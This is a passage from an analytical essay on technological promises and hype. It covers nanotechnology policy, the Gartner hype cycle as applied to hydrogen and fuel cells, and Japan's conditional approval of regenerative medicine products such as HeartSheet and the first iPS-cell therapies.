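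These numbers fit Rip's account but don't prove it. Companies might have chosen not to report even if they had always described their materials as ordinary, because reporting took time, could reveal trade secrets and brought them little in return. The low participation is better evidence that voluntary schemes leave regulators poorly informed about a market. The EPA made reporting compulsory in 2017.

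In the same month that it opened the scheme, the EPA announced that a nanoscale version of a chemical already on its official list would not count as a new chemical if the molecule was the same. A company could therefore patent a powder for what its small size made possible, then sell it under rules that ignored size. It could do so honestly, because the underlying law, which Congress wrote in 1976, defined chemicals by their molecular identity. Van Lente and colleagues describe a similar dispute over whether nano-silver was an old material or a new one, which followed the EPA's conditional approval of a nano-silver product.

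The European Commission's 2011 definition of a nanomaterial makes it harder to apply the label inconsistently, because it depends on particle size and not on whether anyone calls the material revolutionary. It covers a natural, incidental or manufactured material if at least half of its particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. Counting by number makes the definition broad. For example, a powder with 1,000 round particles 50 nanometres wide and 900 that are 500 nanometres wide is a nanomaterial, because about 53 per cent of its particles are small enough. Those small particles make up only about 0.1 per cent of the powder's weight, because each large particle weighs 1,000 times as much as a small one.

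However, the definition applies to particles, and the features on a chip are not particles, so the industry that contributed most to the trillion-dollar market falls largely outside it. The exclusion is reasonable because people don't inhale transistors, but it means that the nanotechnology sales figures and the European safety rules largely cover different things.

American spending is similarly unbalanced. In 2024 the agencies spent about 2.4 per cent of the Initiative's money on "responsible development", the category that includes research on health and environmental risks. The 2026 request would cut the whole budget by 32 per cent from the year before and this category by 68 per cent.

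### How a possible future becomes a necessary one

Joly's "economics of techno-scientific promises" describes how promoters persuade a large public to pay in advance. They begin with a problem that everyone recognises, such as disease or hunger, and present their technology as the solution. They need specialists to vouch for it, or other scientists will discredit the promise. They then warn that rivals are already moving and latecomers will get nothing, so that developing the technology comes to seem necessary rather than optional for a country. Other ways of solving the problem receive less money and fall behind, which is partly why they later look like poor choices.

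Nanotechnology followed this pattern closely. Joly quotes an American under-secretary of commerce who said in 2004 that "it would be unethical, in my view, to attempt to halt" progress in the field, because it might feed the hungry and cure the blind. Danish politicians told Selin that their scientists must not be left behind. Each new national programme strengthens this argument by giving other countries another rival to point to.

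After 25 years of funding, the National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (2025)* warns that the United States risks losing its leadership just as its investment begins to pay off. Politicians can use the publication data to claim either a lead or a crisis. By Roco's count, the American share of nanotechnology papers fell from 25 per cent in 2010 to about 13 per cent in 2022. But American researchers contributed to about 65 per cent of the nanotechnology papers in *Nature*, *Science* and one other leading journal, and that share had barely changed since 2015.

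Urgency is sometimes real. American chip makers really did lose the race to sell the 64K memory chip, but that was a single product, and customers could switch suppliers at once. In nanotechnology, a country can be ahead in catalysts and behind in medical particles, so it isn't obvious what losing the whole field would mean.

Joly's alternative is "collective experimentation", in which people with a shared concern try out solutions together, as programmers do with open-source software. He admits that this is slow and that many people will wait for others to do the work. Volunteers would also struggle to pay for a chip factory. His criticism is more useful as a reason to fund several options than as a plan for replacing large programmes.

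### Should ethicists study futures that may never come?

The promises made for nanotechnology also raised big worries. Research funding came with money to study the technology's ethical and social effects, and some ethicists spent it on research into brain implants and enhanced humans. In *If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to how they reasoned. An ethicist begins by saying that if nanotechnology makes it possible to enhance the brain, society will face a problem of fairness. A few pages later, the ethicist has dropped the "if" and treats the problem as one that society must deal with now.

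If, for illustration, brain enhancement depends on three independent advances, each with a 20 per cent chance, the chance of all three is 0.8 per cent (0.2³). Anyone who drops the "if" treats this outcome as certain. Nordmann thought such arguments wasted ethicists' limited time, since those who debate immortality have less time for the particles that factory workers are already breathing. The arguments also help the technology's promoters, because a solemn discussion of its dangers makes it seem more likely. Joly similarly complains that grey goo brought nanotechnology a great deal of attention despite having little to do with actual research.

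The main reply is that waiting for certainty has drawbacks too. David Collingridge pointed out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can change a technology most easily when it is young and they know least about its effects. By the time they understand the effects, industries have grown up around it. If ethicists had kept away from nanotechnology until its products were common, officials would have faced even less outside scrutiny when deciding how to define it and whether small particles counted as new chemicals. A remote possibility may also deserve some attention if the harm would be very great or preparation would take few resources.

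Nordmann was criticising people who treat an imagined future as settled, so his objection doesn't rule out examining early decisions. An ethicist can ask what a reporting rule should cover without assuming which materials will succeed. His argument is weaker against studying unlikely disasters, provided that people state how unlikely the disasters are and treat them as hypothetical throughout.

### What nanotechnology has delivered

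The National Academies' 2025 review credits nanotechnology with contributing to COVID-19 vaccines, home COVID-19 tests and advanced semiconductors. The messenger RNA in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines breaks down quickly in the body, so manufacturers enclose it in tiny fatty particles that carry it into cells. In 2025 the Nobel prize in chemistry went to Omar Yaghi and two other scientists for metal-organic frameworks, crystals with so many tiny pores that a few grams have an internal surface the size of a football pitch. Companies already sell some of these frameworks to capture carbon dioxide and collect water from air.

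The Initiative deserves only part of the credit. Chemists discovered the first of these frameworks in the late 1980s, home pregnancy tests were using similar paper strips at about the same time, and chip makers had their own reasons to shrink transistors. Participating agencies did fund Yaghi's research, and public money may have helped several of these products arrive sooner. Kiley compares some $40 billion of government spending with almost $1 trillion in company sales over two decades and calls the effect a tremendous multiplier. But sales aren't profits, and companies would have made many of those sales without the government spending.

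Nobody has built Drexler's machines, and most of the early products were modest improvements such as stain-resistant clothing and lighter car parts. A less visible but perhaps more lasting result is the clean rooms, microscopes and skilled staff that the Initiative helped to pay for. Thousands of researchers from universities and companies share them every year, and the equipment is useful whether or not they call their work nanotechnology. In 2023 the president's science advisers recommended ending the 2003 law or substantially revising it. The National Academies want to keep the programme but concentrate it on these facilities and rename it the National Nanotechnology Infrastructure.

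## Hydrogen and fuel cells: testing the hype cycle

Hydrogen has disappointed its backers several times, and each time new ones have come forward. The best-known account of such ups and downs is the hype cycle, in which excitement is followed by disappointment and then recovery. Gartner, an American technology research and advisory firm, has published it as a curve since 1995. Whether the return of pig organs after some 20 years of disappointment was to be expected or was a lucky exception depends on how many technologies follow the curve.

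### A curve made of two curves

Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe five phases. A breakthrough or demonstration, the "technology trigger", brings publicity, usually before there is a usable product. Press coverage and start-ups multiply until the "peak of inflated expectations". The first products then disappoint people, and many suppliers fail or merge in the "trough of disillusionment". The survivors improve their products and climb the "slope of enlightenment", which starts when less than 5 per cent of potential customers have adopted the technology. At about 30 per cent, the technology reaches the "plateau of productivity". The full cycle normally takes five to eight years, but it can take two decades. Linden and Fenn advise companies not to buy or ignore a technology just because of how fashionable it is.

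Gartner's analysts decide by consensus where to place each technology on the curve. They judge mainly by excitement at the start of the curve and mainly by maturity and customer adoption later, so the curve's height doesn't measure the same thing throughout. Some versions label the vertical axis "visibility" and others "expectations", an ambiguity that Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, count among the model's weaknesses. An explosion at a hydrogen filling station, for example, would make hydrogen more visible but lower people's expectations of it.

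The change of measure can produce a recovery that isn't in the data. The table shows an imaginary technology.

| Year | Newspaper articles | Share of potential customers using it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 800 | 1% |
| 6 | 200 | 3% |
| 12 | 100 | 35% |

Attention falls throughout and use rises throughout, so neither column has a trough. But a curve that takes its first two points from the article column and its last from the customer column will show a peak, a trough and a recovery. Linden and Fenn do say that media interest often has a second, smaller peak as adoption begins. That would be a real recovery of attention, but it would have to appear in the attention figures alone.

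Linden and Fenn also allow for many exceptions. Text messaging, a "fast-track" technology, skipped the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, which they said included artificial intelligence, go through the cycle repeatedly, while "ghost" technologies stay in the trough for years and "extinct" ones never reach the plateau. These categories are sensible, but together they cover almost anything that could happen to a technology. Foss's complaint about performativity, that no event could count against it, could therefore be made about the curve too. To test the curve, researchers need a narrower claim, such as that most technologies recover after a disappointment.

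### How many technologies complete the course

Most academic tests have looked for hype in counts of patents, news stories and web searches. According to Shi and Herniman, these tests have done little more than confirm that hypes exist. A rise and fall in news coverage is weak support for the model, because coverage of films and political scandals shows the same pattern. Each measure also reflects the attention of a different group. Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert, who reviewed this literature in 2016, suggested that different groups may have their own hypes because they read different things. Early users follow technical publications and later ones follow the mass media, so hype about one technology can peak at two different times. They prefer to treat hype as an episode within a technology's ordinary growth rather than as a separate curve.

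The choice of examples matters even more. Linden and Fenn mention email and the internet, which people remember because they succeeded. Suppose 100 technologies fall into the trough and 40 recover, and people remember all 40 successes but only 10 of the 60 failures. A researcher who studies the 50 remembered cases will conclude that 80 per cent recover, when the true figure is 40 per cent. This survivorship bias makes the curve look more reliable than it is.

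*The Economist* (2024) reduced this problem by following breakthrough technologies over time, including those that failed. It estimated that perhaps a fifth went from excitement through disappointment to widespread use, and that about six in ten of those that fell into the trough did not come out again. These figures imply that only about half of the technologies had a trough at all, since the 40 per cent that came out of it make up a fifth of the total. The estimates are rough because they depend on judgements about what counts as a trough and as widespread use. Some of the technologies counted as failures may also recover later, as pig organs would have if the count had been made in 2015.

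In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than older superconductors. They found that the patterns varied a great deal, which casts doubt on the idea of a single typical shape. Since they chose three fields already known for hype, their study can't show how common hype is or how often fields recover from it. They also concluded that a field's ability to survive disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact, and fuel cells are a good example.

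### Fuel cells after 2001

A fuel cell combines hydrogen with oxygen from the air to produce electricity, heat and water. In the late 1990s, Daimler and other car makers spoke of selling hydrogen cars by about 2004. Heating companies were meanwhile developing stationary fuel cells that would supply a house with heat and power from the cellar. Press attention in German-speaking Europe peaked in 2001, when the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* published 120 articles on fuel cells, compared with 170 on the death of Princess Diana in 1997.

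*Hopes, Hypes & Disappointments* (Konrad and Ruef, 2007) compared press attention to fuel cells with what companies, researchers and governments were doing between 1993 and 2006. After 2001, newspapers lost interest, and people expected the market for stationary fuel cells to develop later than they had hoped. But work on the technology did not fall with the press coverage. The Swiss company Hexis had installed more than 100 early units and went on to test a new model. The heating firm Vaillant tested 56 units in the field. New regular conferences appeared, and German public programmes continued to grow. Siemens and its partners, however, gave up a plant that combined a fuel cell with a small gas turbine, because nobody made a suitable turbine.

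Annette Ruef and Jochen Markard explained this in their full 2010 study by distinguishing expectations about a project, a field and society. After 2001, people lowered their expectations of the field, such as that fuel cells would heat a large share of homes. But the broader hope for a cleaner and more secure energy supply remained, and it still gave governments a reason to fund the field. The years of excitement had also left behind associations, research networks and funding schemes. In van Lente's terms, the promise had already turned into requirements and organisations that could continue after the excitement faded.

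Part of this persistence may be delay. A government that approves a five-year programme at the peak will still be paying for it well into the trough, so a study that ends in 2006 can't fully distinguish commitment from money already promised. Elsewhere the disappointment did more damage. Bakker and Budde, in *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes*, describe hydrogen researchers who struggled to raise money, especially from private sources, and blamed their own earlier overpromising. In *Technological hype and disappointment* (2012), they add that the damage was worst where high hopes had not led to stable institutions and long-term commitments. That fits the German case well, since Germany had such commitments.

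Patenting also remained strong. SCI's *Renewed faith in fuel cells* counts 4,940 applications between 2001 and 2010, nearly double the number in the previous decade, but notes that relatively few had led to widespread commercial success. An analyst in 2010 could have placed fuel cells in the trough because they had few customers, or on the slope because research was growing, but neither placement would have shown whether more customers would come.

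### Arenas where rival claims compete

Expectations also influenced which hydrogen technologies received money. In *Arenas of expectations for hydrogen technologies*, Bakker, van Lente and Meeus (2011) call the settings where this happens arenas of expectations. They divide the participants into enactors, who develop a particular option and make claims for it, and selectors, who compare the claims and decide what to support. Before there is a market, selectors can't compare sales or prices, so they have to compare expectations.

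The study examines hydrogen storage in cars. Hydrogen gas takes up a lot of room, so engineers compress it, cool it until it is liquid, or let a metal absorb it to form a metal hydride. Hydrides have long been promising but underdeveloped. According to the study's working-paper version, their developers have still kept them on research agendas for over 40 years by renewing expectations about future performance.

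Bakker and colleagues (2012), in *Credible expectations*, break such a claim into three parts, using the hydrogen programme of the American Department of Energy. An enactor points to present performance and past progress, describes a path to further progress, and sets an end target that serves a social need. An invented example shows how much depends on the path. Suppose a car needs 5 kilograms of hydrogen, and hydrogen makes up 2 per cent of the weight of a full hydride tank, so the tank weighs 250 kilograms. At the target of 6 per cent, it would weigh about 83. If the figure rose from 1 to 2 per cent over the past ten years, a cautious selector may assume one more percentage point per decade and expect to wait 40 years. The enactor may instead describe the same progress as a doubling every ten years, which would reach the target in about 16.

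Selectors sometimes have a stake in what they judge. A ministry that runs a hydrogen programme has to choose between storage methods, but it also has to defend hydrogen to whoever approves its budget. If every storage method looks hopeless, so does the hydrogen car, which gives the ministry a reason to keep at least one promising candidate. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (Budde et al., 2015) compares hybrid cars with fuel-cell cars and concludes that companies have a strong incentive to raise expectations when a technology needs new infrastructure. Hybrids can use existing petrol stations, but a car maker that wants to sell hydrogen cars has to persuade somebody else to build filling stations first.

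California had 65 hydrogen stations in 2023 but 57 in August 2026, and only about two thirds of those worked, as Zaremba (2026) reports in *Only 7% of Global Green Hydrogen Capacity Was Finished on Schedule*. Driving a mile on hydrogen cost about four times as much as on petrol.

### The green hydrogen wave

The latest wave of excitement is mostly about how to make hydrogen. Producers of green hydrogen use renewable electricity to split water in an electrolyser. They hope to supply steelworks, chemical plants and ships, which can't easily switch to electricity.

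Odenweller and Ueckerdt (2025), in *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, tracked 190 projects due to start in 2023. By 2021, companies had announced 4.3 gigawatts (GW) of new electrolyser capacity for 2023. The total fell to 2.6 GW by 2022 and 1.0 GW by 2023. Only 0.3 GW, or 7 per cent of the original total, was running on time. Even that percentage overstates the success of the 2021 announcements, because virtually none of those projects finished on schedule, and almost all of the 0.3 GW came from projects announced later. Of the capacity announced by 2021, 86 per cent was late and 14 per cent had disappeared from the database.

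A late plant may still open, so these figures measure how reliable the announcements were, not how many projects will eventually succeed. The period was also unusual, with supply problems after the pandemic, an energy crisis in Europe and rising interest rates. But the next results were no better. IT:U's *Hydrogen project evaluation*, an update by Ueckerdt's group, reports that 4 per cent of capacity was finished on time, or 0.5 GW of the 12.5 GW that companies had announced a year earlier.

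While near-term plans shrank, announced capacity for 2030 rose from 161 to 422 GW between the 2021 and 2023 lists. About 97 per cent of it was still at the concept or feasibility-study stage. Odenweller and Ueckerdt estimate that building all of it would take $1.3 trillion in subsidies without a carbon price. A company risks little by announcing a plant for a distant year, and may improve its chances of getting government support. A long list of projects is therefore poor evidence that developers expect to build them all.

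Electrolyser capacity has still grown quickly, by more than 50 per cent a year over five years, according to IT:U. About 0.9 GW was operating in 2023. Growth of 50 per cent a year from there would give roughly 16 GW in 2030, only 4 per cent of the 422 GW that companies had announced.

### Hydrogen in 2026

Whether hydrogen is now in a trough depends on the measure. The IEA's *The hydrogen sector continues to grow despite persistent barriers and project cancellations* put potential production in 2030 at 37 million tonnes a year, down from 49 million in the previous review. These totals include hydrogen from fossil fuels with carbon capture. According to Decarbonfuse's *IEA cuts 2030 clean hydrogen outlook by 40% as investment stalls*, the agency lowered the figure to 27 million tonnes in June 2026 and thought just over 6 million had a strong chance of being produced by 2030. A year earlier,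 it had put the amount with a strong chance at 10 million.

Spending and production, meanwhile, have risen. The Hydrogen Council, an industry group, expects total investment since 2020 to reach $130 billion this year, although McDonnell (2026), in *Hydrogen investment projected to hit a bureaucratic cap on growth*, notes that the pace of new investment is slowing. BusinessGreen's *Global clean hydrogen industry celebrates doubling in production over past year* (2026) reports that production doubled in a year. Production can grow while projects are cancelled because some companies are opening plants they approved several years ago while others are dropping plans they never financed. Whether an analyst places hydrogen in the trough or on the slope of the hype cycle therefore depends on whether they track announcements or output.

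Demand is now the main obstacle. Buyers signed new agreements for 1.7 million tonnes a year in 2025, but only a fifth of the agreements were firm, according to the IEA. Hydrogen Fuel News' *Hydrogen's Execution Gap* (2026) describes a fortnight in which the projects that advanced were tied to an existing user, such as a refinery, a steelworks or a bus depot. *We fact-checked 100 hydrogen-infrastructure projects announced in 2023–24* (2026), from the same publication, found that half had been built, a third were still only plans, and developers had officially cancelled almost none. Developers rarely admit that a project has failed, so counts of cancellations will understate failure.

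Some of the renewed interest has little to do with the maturity of the technology. Zaremba writes that the war in Iran revived hopes for hydrogen as an alternative to oil and gas. The uses have also changed, from cars and home heating around 2001 to steel and fertiliser, and in November 2026 Hydrogen Fuel News described data centres as a new use for fuel cells. Calling this the recovery of one technology is misleading, because a company that went bankrupt making fuel cells for cellars gains nothing when a steelworks orders an electrolyser 20 years later, even though both count as hydrogen.

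### Analysts who sell the future

Companies pay for Gartner's charts to help them decide when to invest in a technology. Pollock and Williams call firms like Gartner "promissory organisations" because they sell judgements about the future and influence it by doing so. In their view, the hype cycle and similar charts affect when companies invest, what governments fund and which start-ups people take seriously. Konrad and Ruef had already noticed this double role among consultants, who supply seemingly objective forecasts and may then run projects to introduce the same technology.

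Pollock and Williams interviewed Gartner's analysts about how they make the chart. Each technology is a dot on the chart, often with its own analyst, and dozens of colleagues may argue over where to place it. One analyst described banks that spent their innovation budgets partly according to the charts, and another said that suppliers sometimes changed their plans to fit the charts. The analysts also admitted mistakes, such as missing the importance of the smartphone, and they now use that example to warn new colleagues.

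Two working rules described by Gartner analysts weaken the chart as evidence for the cycle. One analyst said that a dot never moves backwards, because that would mean admitting an error. Gartner has broken this rule, for example by moving two kinds of AI service backwards in 2024, but the rule still favours the appearance of progress. Another analyst described a three-year limit on how long a technology can stay on a chart. Linden and Fenn estimate that a normal cycle takes five to eight years, so such a chart would drop most technologies before they finished the cycle. Researchers who want to know whether technologies recover therefore need sales or usage figures.

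### Does belief in the cycle help technologies recover?

The hype cycle can reassure backers of a failing technology because its chart shows a recovery after the trough. Relying on that can lose them money. Suppose a company has to spend another 10 million on a technology that will be worth 20 million if it recovers and nothing if it doesn't. Continuing makes sense only if the chance of recovery is above 50 per cent. A manager who takes the curve literally expects to gain nearly 10 million, while a manager who uses *The Economist*'s estimate of four in ten expects to lose 2 million (0.4 × 20 less 10).

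Belief in the cycle might raise the chance of a recovery. If enough backers stay because they expect one, engineers keep their jobs and may solve the problem, which would make the cycle self-fulfilling. The belief could also be self-defeating, because customers who expect a trough may delay their orders until it is over, and investors may wait for cheaper shares, so that sound companies run out of money. In some cases the belief will make no difference, because a steelworks won't pay several times more for its fuel, however long backers wait.

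The interviews show that the chart can affect funding, but not that it makes technologies more or less likely to succeed. Analysts also have an interest in seeming influential. The three-year limit may offer a better test, at least for charts on which Gartner applied it strictly. If a technology leaves the chart only because its time is up, researchers could check whether its funding then changes compared with similar technologies that stayed. This would come close to Biggs's ideal of a belief that changes for arbitrary reasons.

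Little in hydrogen's history suggests that belief in the hype cycle kept fuel cell work going. Climate policy and the programmes left over from the boom are enough to explain why the work continued in Germany after 2001.

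## Stem-cell medicine in Japan: a promise written into drug law

Promises about nanotechnology and hydrogen brought in public money. In Japan, the promise of stem-cell medicine also changed what the law requires companies to prove before they can sell a treatment. Since November 2014, companies have been able to sell some cell and gene therapies for years before showing that they work. These therapies are part of regenerative medicine, which aims to repair or replace damaged tissue, usually with living cells.

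### From a laboratory discovery to two laws

*Reflection on the enactment and impact of safety laws for regenerative medicine* (Takashima, Morrison and Minari, 2021) dates intensive state support for the field to 2000, when the government began a funding stream for genome research. A discovery in 2006 made the field a national cause. Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi of Kyoto University added four genes to ordinary mouse cells and turned them into cells very like embryonic stem cells. These induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells can develop into almost any type of cell in the body, and researchers don't have to destroy an embryo to make them. The Kyoto group and a group in Wisconsin both reported human iPS cells in November 2007.

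*Regulatory Redemption and the All Japan System* (Sleeboom-Faulkner, 2025) describes how the government responded. Japanese researchers had complained for years about slow regulation, and could now add that Americans might treat the first patient. In 2013, the year after Yamanaka won a Nobel prize, Shinzo Abe's government committed 110 billion yen (about $1.1 billion) to iPS research over ten years. It hoped for treatments for an ageing population and exports for a weak economy. One iPS scientist told Sleeboom-Faulkner that the health ministry kept asking when clinical use would begin.

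Officials also had a reason to tighten the rules. In 2010 a customer of a South Korean firm died of a blocked lung artery after receiving stem cells at a private clinic in Japan. Existing laws gave doctors wide freedom to offer such treatments. Parliament therefore passed two laws in 2013, and both took effect in November 2014. The Act on the Safety of Regenerative Medicine brought clinics and academic researchers under closer review. The revised Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Act gave companies a faster way to sell their products.

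The committee that prepared the Safety Act had trouble with the name "regenerative medicine" because the name contains a promise that the treatment will regenerate tissue. Defining the field by intent would include treatments that did nothing, while defining it by success would exclude everything still in development. Legislators settled on the term "regenerative medicine et cetera" and defined it by purpose, so a clinic can legally offer a treatment under that name even if it doesn't regenerate tissue. Manufacturing Chemist's *Impact of Japan's regenerative medicine regulatory reforms* reports that clinics have since filed many more applications for treatments in the lowest-risk class, often without credible evidence that they work. The finding comes from Douglas Sipp and Hideyuki Okano, a leading iPS researcher.

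### Selling first and proving later

A company seeking ordinary approval has to show in clinical trials that its product is effective and safe. Kishioka (2026), in *Japan's Regulatory Framework and Recent Updates on Regenerative Medical Products*, sets out the alternative, called conditional and time-limited approval. Kishioka is a review director at the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), which assesses applications for the health ministry. The minister can grant this approval if three things are true:

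- the product is heterogeneous, as living cells are, since they vary from one donor or batch to the next;
- reviewers predict that it will have the claimed effect;
- they do not expect its side effects to outweigh that effect.

Approval lasts up to seven years, and the minister can extend it by up to three. During that time the company must collect data on patients and apply again. If it can't show that the product works, it loses the approval. In effect, the law lets a company sell a treatment on the expectation that it will work, and in return the company promises to prove it by a deadline.

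Public health insurance covers these products in the meantime. According to Sleeboom-Faulkner, patients pay 10 to 30 per cent of the cost, up to a cap of around 100,000 yen. *Comparative lessons in regenerative medicine readiness* (Umemura and Morrison, 2021) explains that in Britain, an agency first compares a treatment's cost with the health it is likely to add, and the National Health Service pays only if the benefit justifies the cost. Britain can also approve a cell therapy conditionally, but companies may then have no buyer for it.

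Companies responded quickly to the Japanese law. Kishioka reports that new clinical trials and requests for PMDA's advice rose sharply when the law took effect and have stayed high since.

### HeartSheet

The first product to receive conditional approval was HeartSheet, from the medical-device company Terumo. Surgeons took muscle from a patient's thigh, technicians grew its cells into thin sheets, and surgeons laid five of these on the failing heart. The ministry approved HeartSheet in September 2015 for five years. Terumo needed longer than expected to sign up hospitals and patients, so in 2019 the ministry extended the period to eight years.

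PMDA's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2024) describes how Terumo tested HeartSheet during those years. The company planned for a very large benefit, assuming that a quarter of untreated patients would die of heart disease within two years but only 5 per cent of treated ones. Of the first 60 patients who gave muscle, 49 received sheets. Most of the others did not because their cells failed to meet the specifications. Terumo compared the 49 with 102 patients who had similar heart failure and did not receive HeartSheet.

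Twenty per cent of the patients treated with HeartSheet died, compared with 28 per cent of the untreated patients, who were ten years older on average. After adjustment for age and other differences, the treated patients died of heart disease at 1.9 times the rate of the untreated ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 4.4, so this difference could easily be chance. The study doesn't show that HeartSheet harmed anyone, or that it had the benefit Terumo had expected.

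Terumo argued that the evidence as a whole was still favourable, and its best figures were for symptoms. Doctors put heart-failure patients into four classes by how much their symptoms limit them. After a year, the share of treated patients in the two worst classes had fallen from 98 to 26 per cent, compared with a fall from 93 to 65 per cent among untreated patients. PMDA gave this little weight because doctors and patients knew who had received the sheets, which could have influenced their judgement. After six months, hearts pumped clearly better in only 8 per cent of treated patients, compared with 17 per cent of untreated patients.

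On 19 July 2024 the ministry's expert panel refused HeartSheet full approval. Terumo announced the end of sales a day later, according to Pharma Japan's *Terumo to End Sale of HeartSheet after Panel's Thumbs-Down* (2024). The panel added that it had not been inappropriate to presume in 2015 that the product would work. That may be right, since a sensible prediction can turn out wrong. But one failure can't show whether the reviewers' standard for such predictions was too low, so we have to look at the other products.

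### Eight conditional approvals and no full one

The table lists the products that have received conditional approval. It draws on Kishioka's timeline and PMDA's *List of Approved Regenerative Medical Products* (2026).

| Product | Treats | Conditional approval | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSheet | Heart failure | September 2015 | Refused full approval, July 2024 |
| Stemirac | Spinal cord injury | December 2018 | No full approval yet |
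| Collategene | Leg ulcers from poor circulation | March 2019 | Lapsed, June 2024 |
| Delytact | Brain cancer | June 2021 | No full approval yet |
| Akuugo | Paralysis after brain injury | July 2024 | No full approval yet |
| Elevidys | Duchenne muscular dystrophy | May 2025 | No full approval yet |
| ReHeart | Heart failure | March 2026 | No full approval yet |
| Amchepry | Parkinson's disease | March 2026 | No full approval yet |

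Two of the eight have left the market and none has earned full approval. This is a poor record for a system based on predicting what will work, but most of the products still have time to earn it, and two finished cases are too few to estimate a failure rate. Reviewers can also attach strict conditions. SanBio, for example, could not ship its product Akuugo until December 2025, when PMDA accepted that the commercial product matched the one in the trial.

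The failures affected prices. Within weeks of the HeartSheet decision, the council that sets prices for public insurance called for reconsidering how insurance covers conditionally approved products. The headlines collected under Pharma Japan's *Japan Panel Says No to Full Approval of HeartSheet* report that the council backed halving the profit component in the price of these products in November 2025, and that Japan adopted new pricing rules in January 2026, starting with Elevidys. They also report that an industry group warned in February that the change could discourage research. Lower profits will probably put off some companies, but insurers will also pay less for a treatment while its benefit is still only predicted.

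### ReHeart and Amchepry

On 6 March 2026 the health ministry conditionally approved the world's first two treatments made from iPS cells. ReHeart (also spelled RiHEART) comes from Cuorips, an Osaka University spin-off. Like HeartSheet, it is a set of cell sheets for the surface of a failing heart, but its cells are grown from a donor's iPS cells, so patients must take anti-rejection drugs for 90 days. Amchepry, from Sumitomo Pharma, consists of young nerve cells that surgeons inject into the brain. The cells are supposed to produce dopamine, the chemical that people with Parkinson's disease lack.

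Cuorips tested ReHeart on eight patients, with no control group. JST's *Japan gives first-ever approval to regenerative medicine products using iPS cells* (2026), an article from Japan's public science agency, states that all eight had milder symptoms and better heart function. PMDA's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2026) gives much less favorable results for the main measure, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, half a year after surgery. On ultrasound, it had improved in two patients, worsened in three and stayed about the same in three, and most of the videos were of poor quality.

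Symptoms improved in all eight patients, and after a year four could take up at least 10 per cent more oxygen during exercise. PMDA warned that psychological effects could have influenced the symptom ratings, and that motivation and rehabilitation could have influenced the exercise results. The HeartSheet study gives good reason to take this warning seriously, because its treated patients also reported much milder symptoms and many untreated ones improved too. PMDA nevertheless concluded that ReHeart could be expected to have "some efficacy", partly because dead heart muscle does not recover by itself.

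Five of the eight patients had serious medical problems during the study, all of which resolved. The investigators blamed none of them on ReHeart, but PMDA thought ReHeart might have contributed to a blood clot in one patient's heart.

Seven patients received Amchepry's cells, and JST reports that the cells produced dopamine in all six patients whose response doctors could assess. According to The Medicine Maker, a trade magazine, several patients also moved better over two years and none had a serious adverse event. Dopamine production is a more objective result than a symptom score, but it doesn't show how much patients benefit. People with Parkinson's also often improve after a placebo. The magazine concludes that both products need larger controlled studies. Yamanaka welcomed the approvals but also called for confirmation "in many more cases".

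Both companies have seven years to provide it. Cuorips must monitor every patient, make sure surgeons are properly trained, and learn more about how the cells act. Its draft plan is to compare 75 treated patients with untreated ones from a separate study. This test is easier to pass than the one HeartSheet failed. Terumo had to show that its patients lived longer before dying of heart disease, whereas Cuorips has to show that more of its patients improve their oxygen uptake without their hearts becoming much larger. Deaths are only a secondary measure. The plan also sets a looser standard of statistical significance, 10 per cent instead of 5. A smaller benefit may be more realistic to look for, but ReHeart could earn full approval without anyone knowing whether it helps patients live longer.

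Public insurance began to cover ReHeart on 1 September 2026, and surgeons in Osaka performed the first insured operation later that month, on a woman in her fifties. Japan Today's *1st public insurance-covered iPS heart sheet surgery conducted in Japan* gives the price as 53.2 million yen per patient. At that price, treating the 75 patients in the follow-up study will cost about 4 billion yen, nearly all of it paid by public insurance. The first commercial patient received Amchepry in October.

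### How a national vision narrows the options

The idea of a sociotechnical imaginary helps explain why Japan was willing to go this far. An imaginary is a vision of a good future that institutions share and build into their programmes and laws. It can include a forecast, but it also contains a view of how people ought to live. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in 2009, in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials mostly presented the state as a regulator controlling a dangerous technology, while South Korean officials presented nuclear power as a way to develop the nation. The technology was much the same in both countries, but the two governments had different ideas of what it was for and what the state owed its citizens.

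Koichi Mikami applied the idea to Japanese regenerative medicine in 2015 and described an "imaginary lock-in", in which the vision itself, rather than past spending, keeps people committed. Once a government has presented regenerative medicine as the nation's route to cures and growth, people tend to see research that doesn't fit the vision as a distraction and demands for more evidence as an obstacle.

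Sleeboom-Faulkner's interviews from 2013 and 2016 show how this can happen in a laboratory. The government organised iPS research as an "All Japan" effort, with Yamanaka's centre in Kyoto supplying cells and methods to other groups. The team planning to treat Parkinson's disease wanted to start with each patient's own cells but ended up using donor cells from the centre's stock. A researcher at another institute had to discard finished tests because the centre had switched to a new method with a Japanese patent. Doctors at Kyoto University's own medical school thought it was too early to treat patients with iPS cells and wanted the money for more urgent work.

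But some of these choices had good practical reasons. Quality control for the first iPS trial, which used a patient's own retinal cells, cost 50 million yen. Donor cells are cheaper because one batch can serve many patients, so a team with no national vision might have chosen them too. Researchers who lost money or independence to the Kyoto centre also had reason to complain about it.

Britain and Japan had fairly similar approaches to embryonic stem cells in 2003, as Mikami and Stephens (2016) note in *Local biologicals and the politics of standardization*. Scientists in both countries later took up iPS cells, but British policy stayed largely focused on embryonic cells while Japan rebuilt its research and regulation around iPS cells. The discovery of iPS cells alone can't explain this difference, because both countries had access to it. But Japan had also struggled to get embryonic research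 going and had a national success to build on, so the vision was probably only one of several causes.

### Competing through lighter rules

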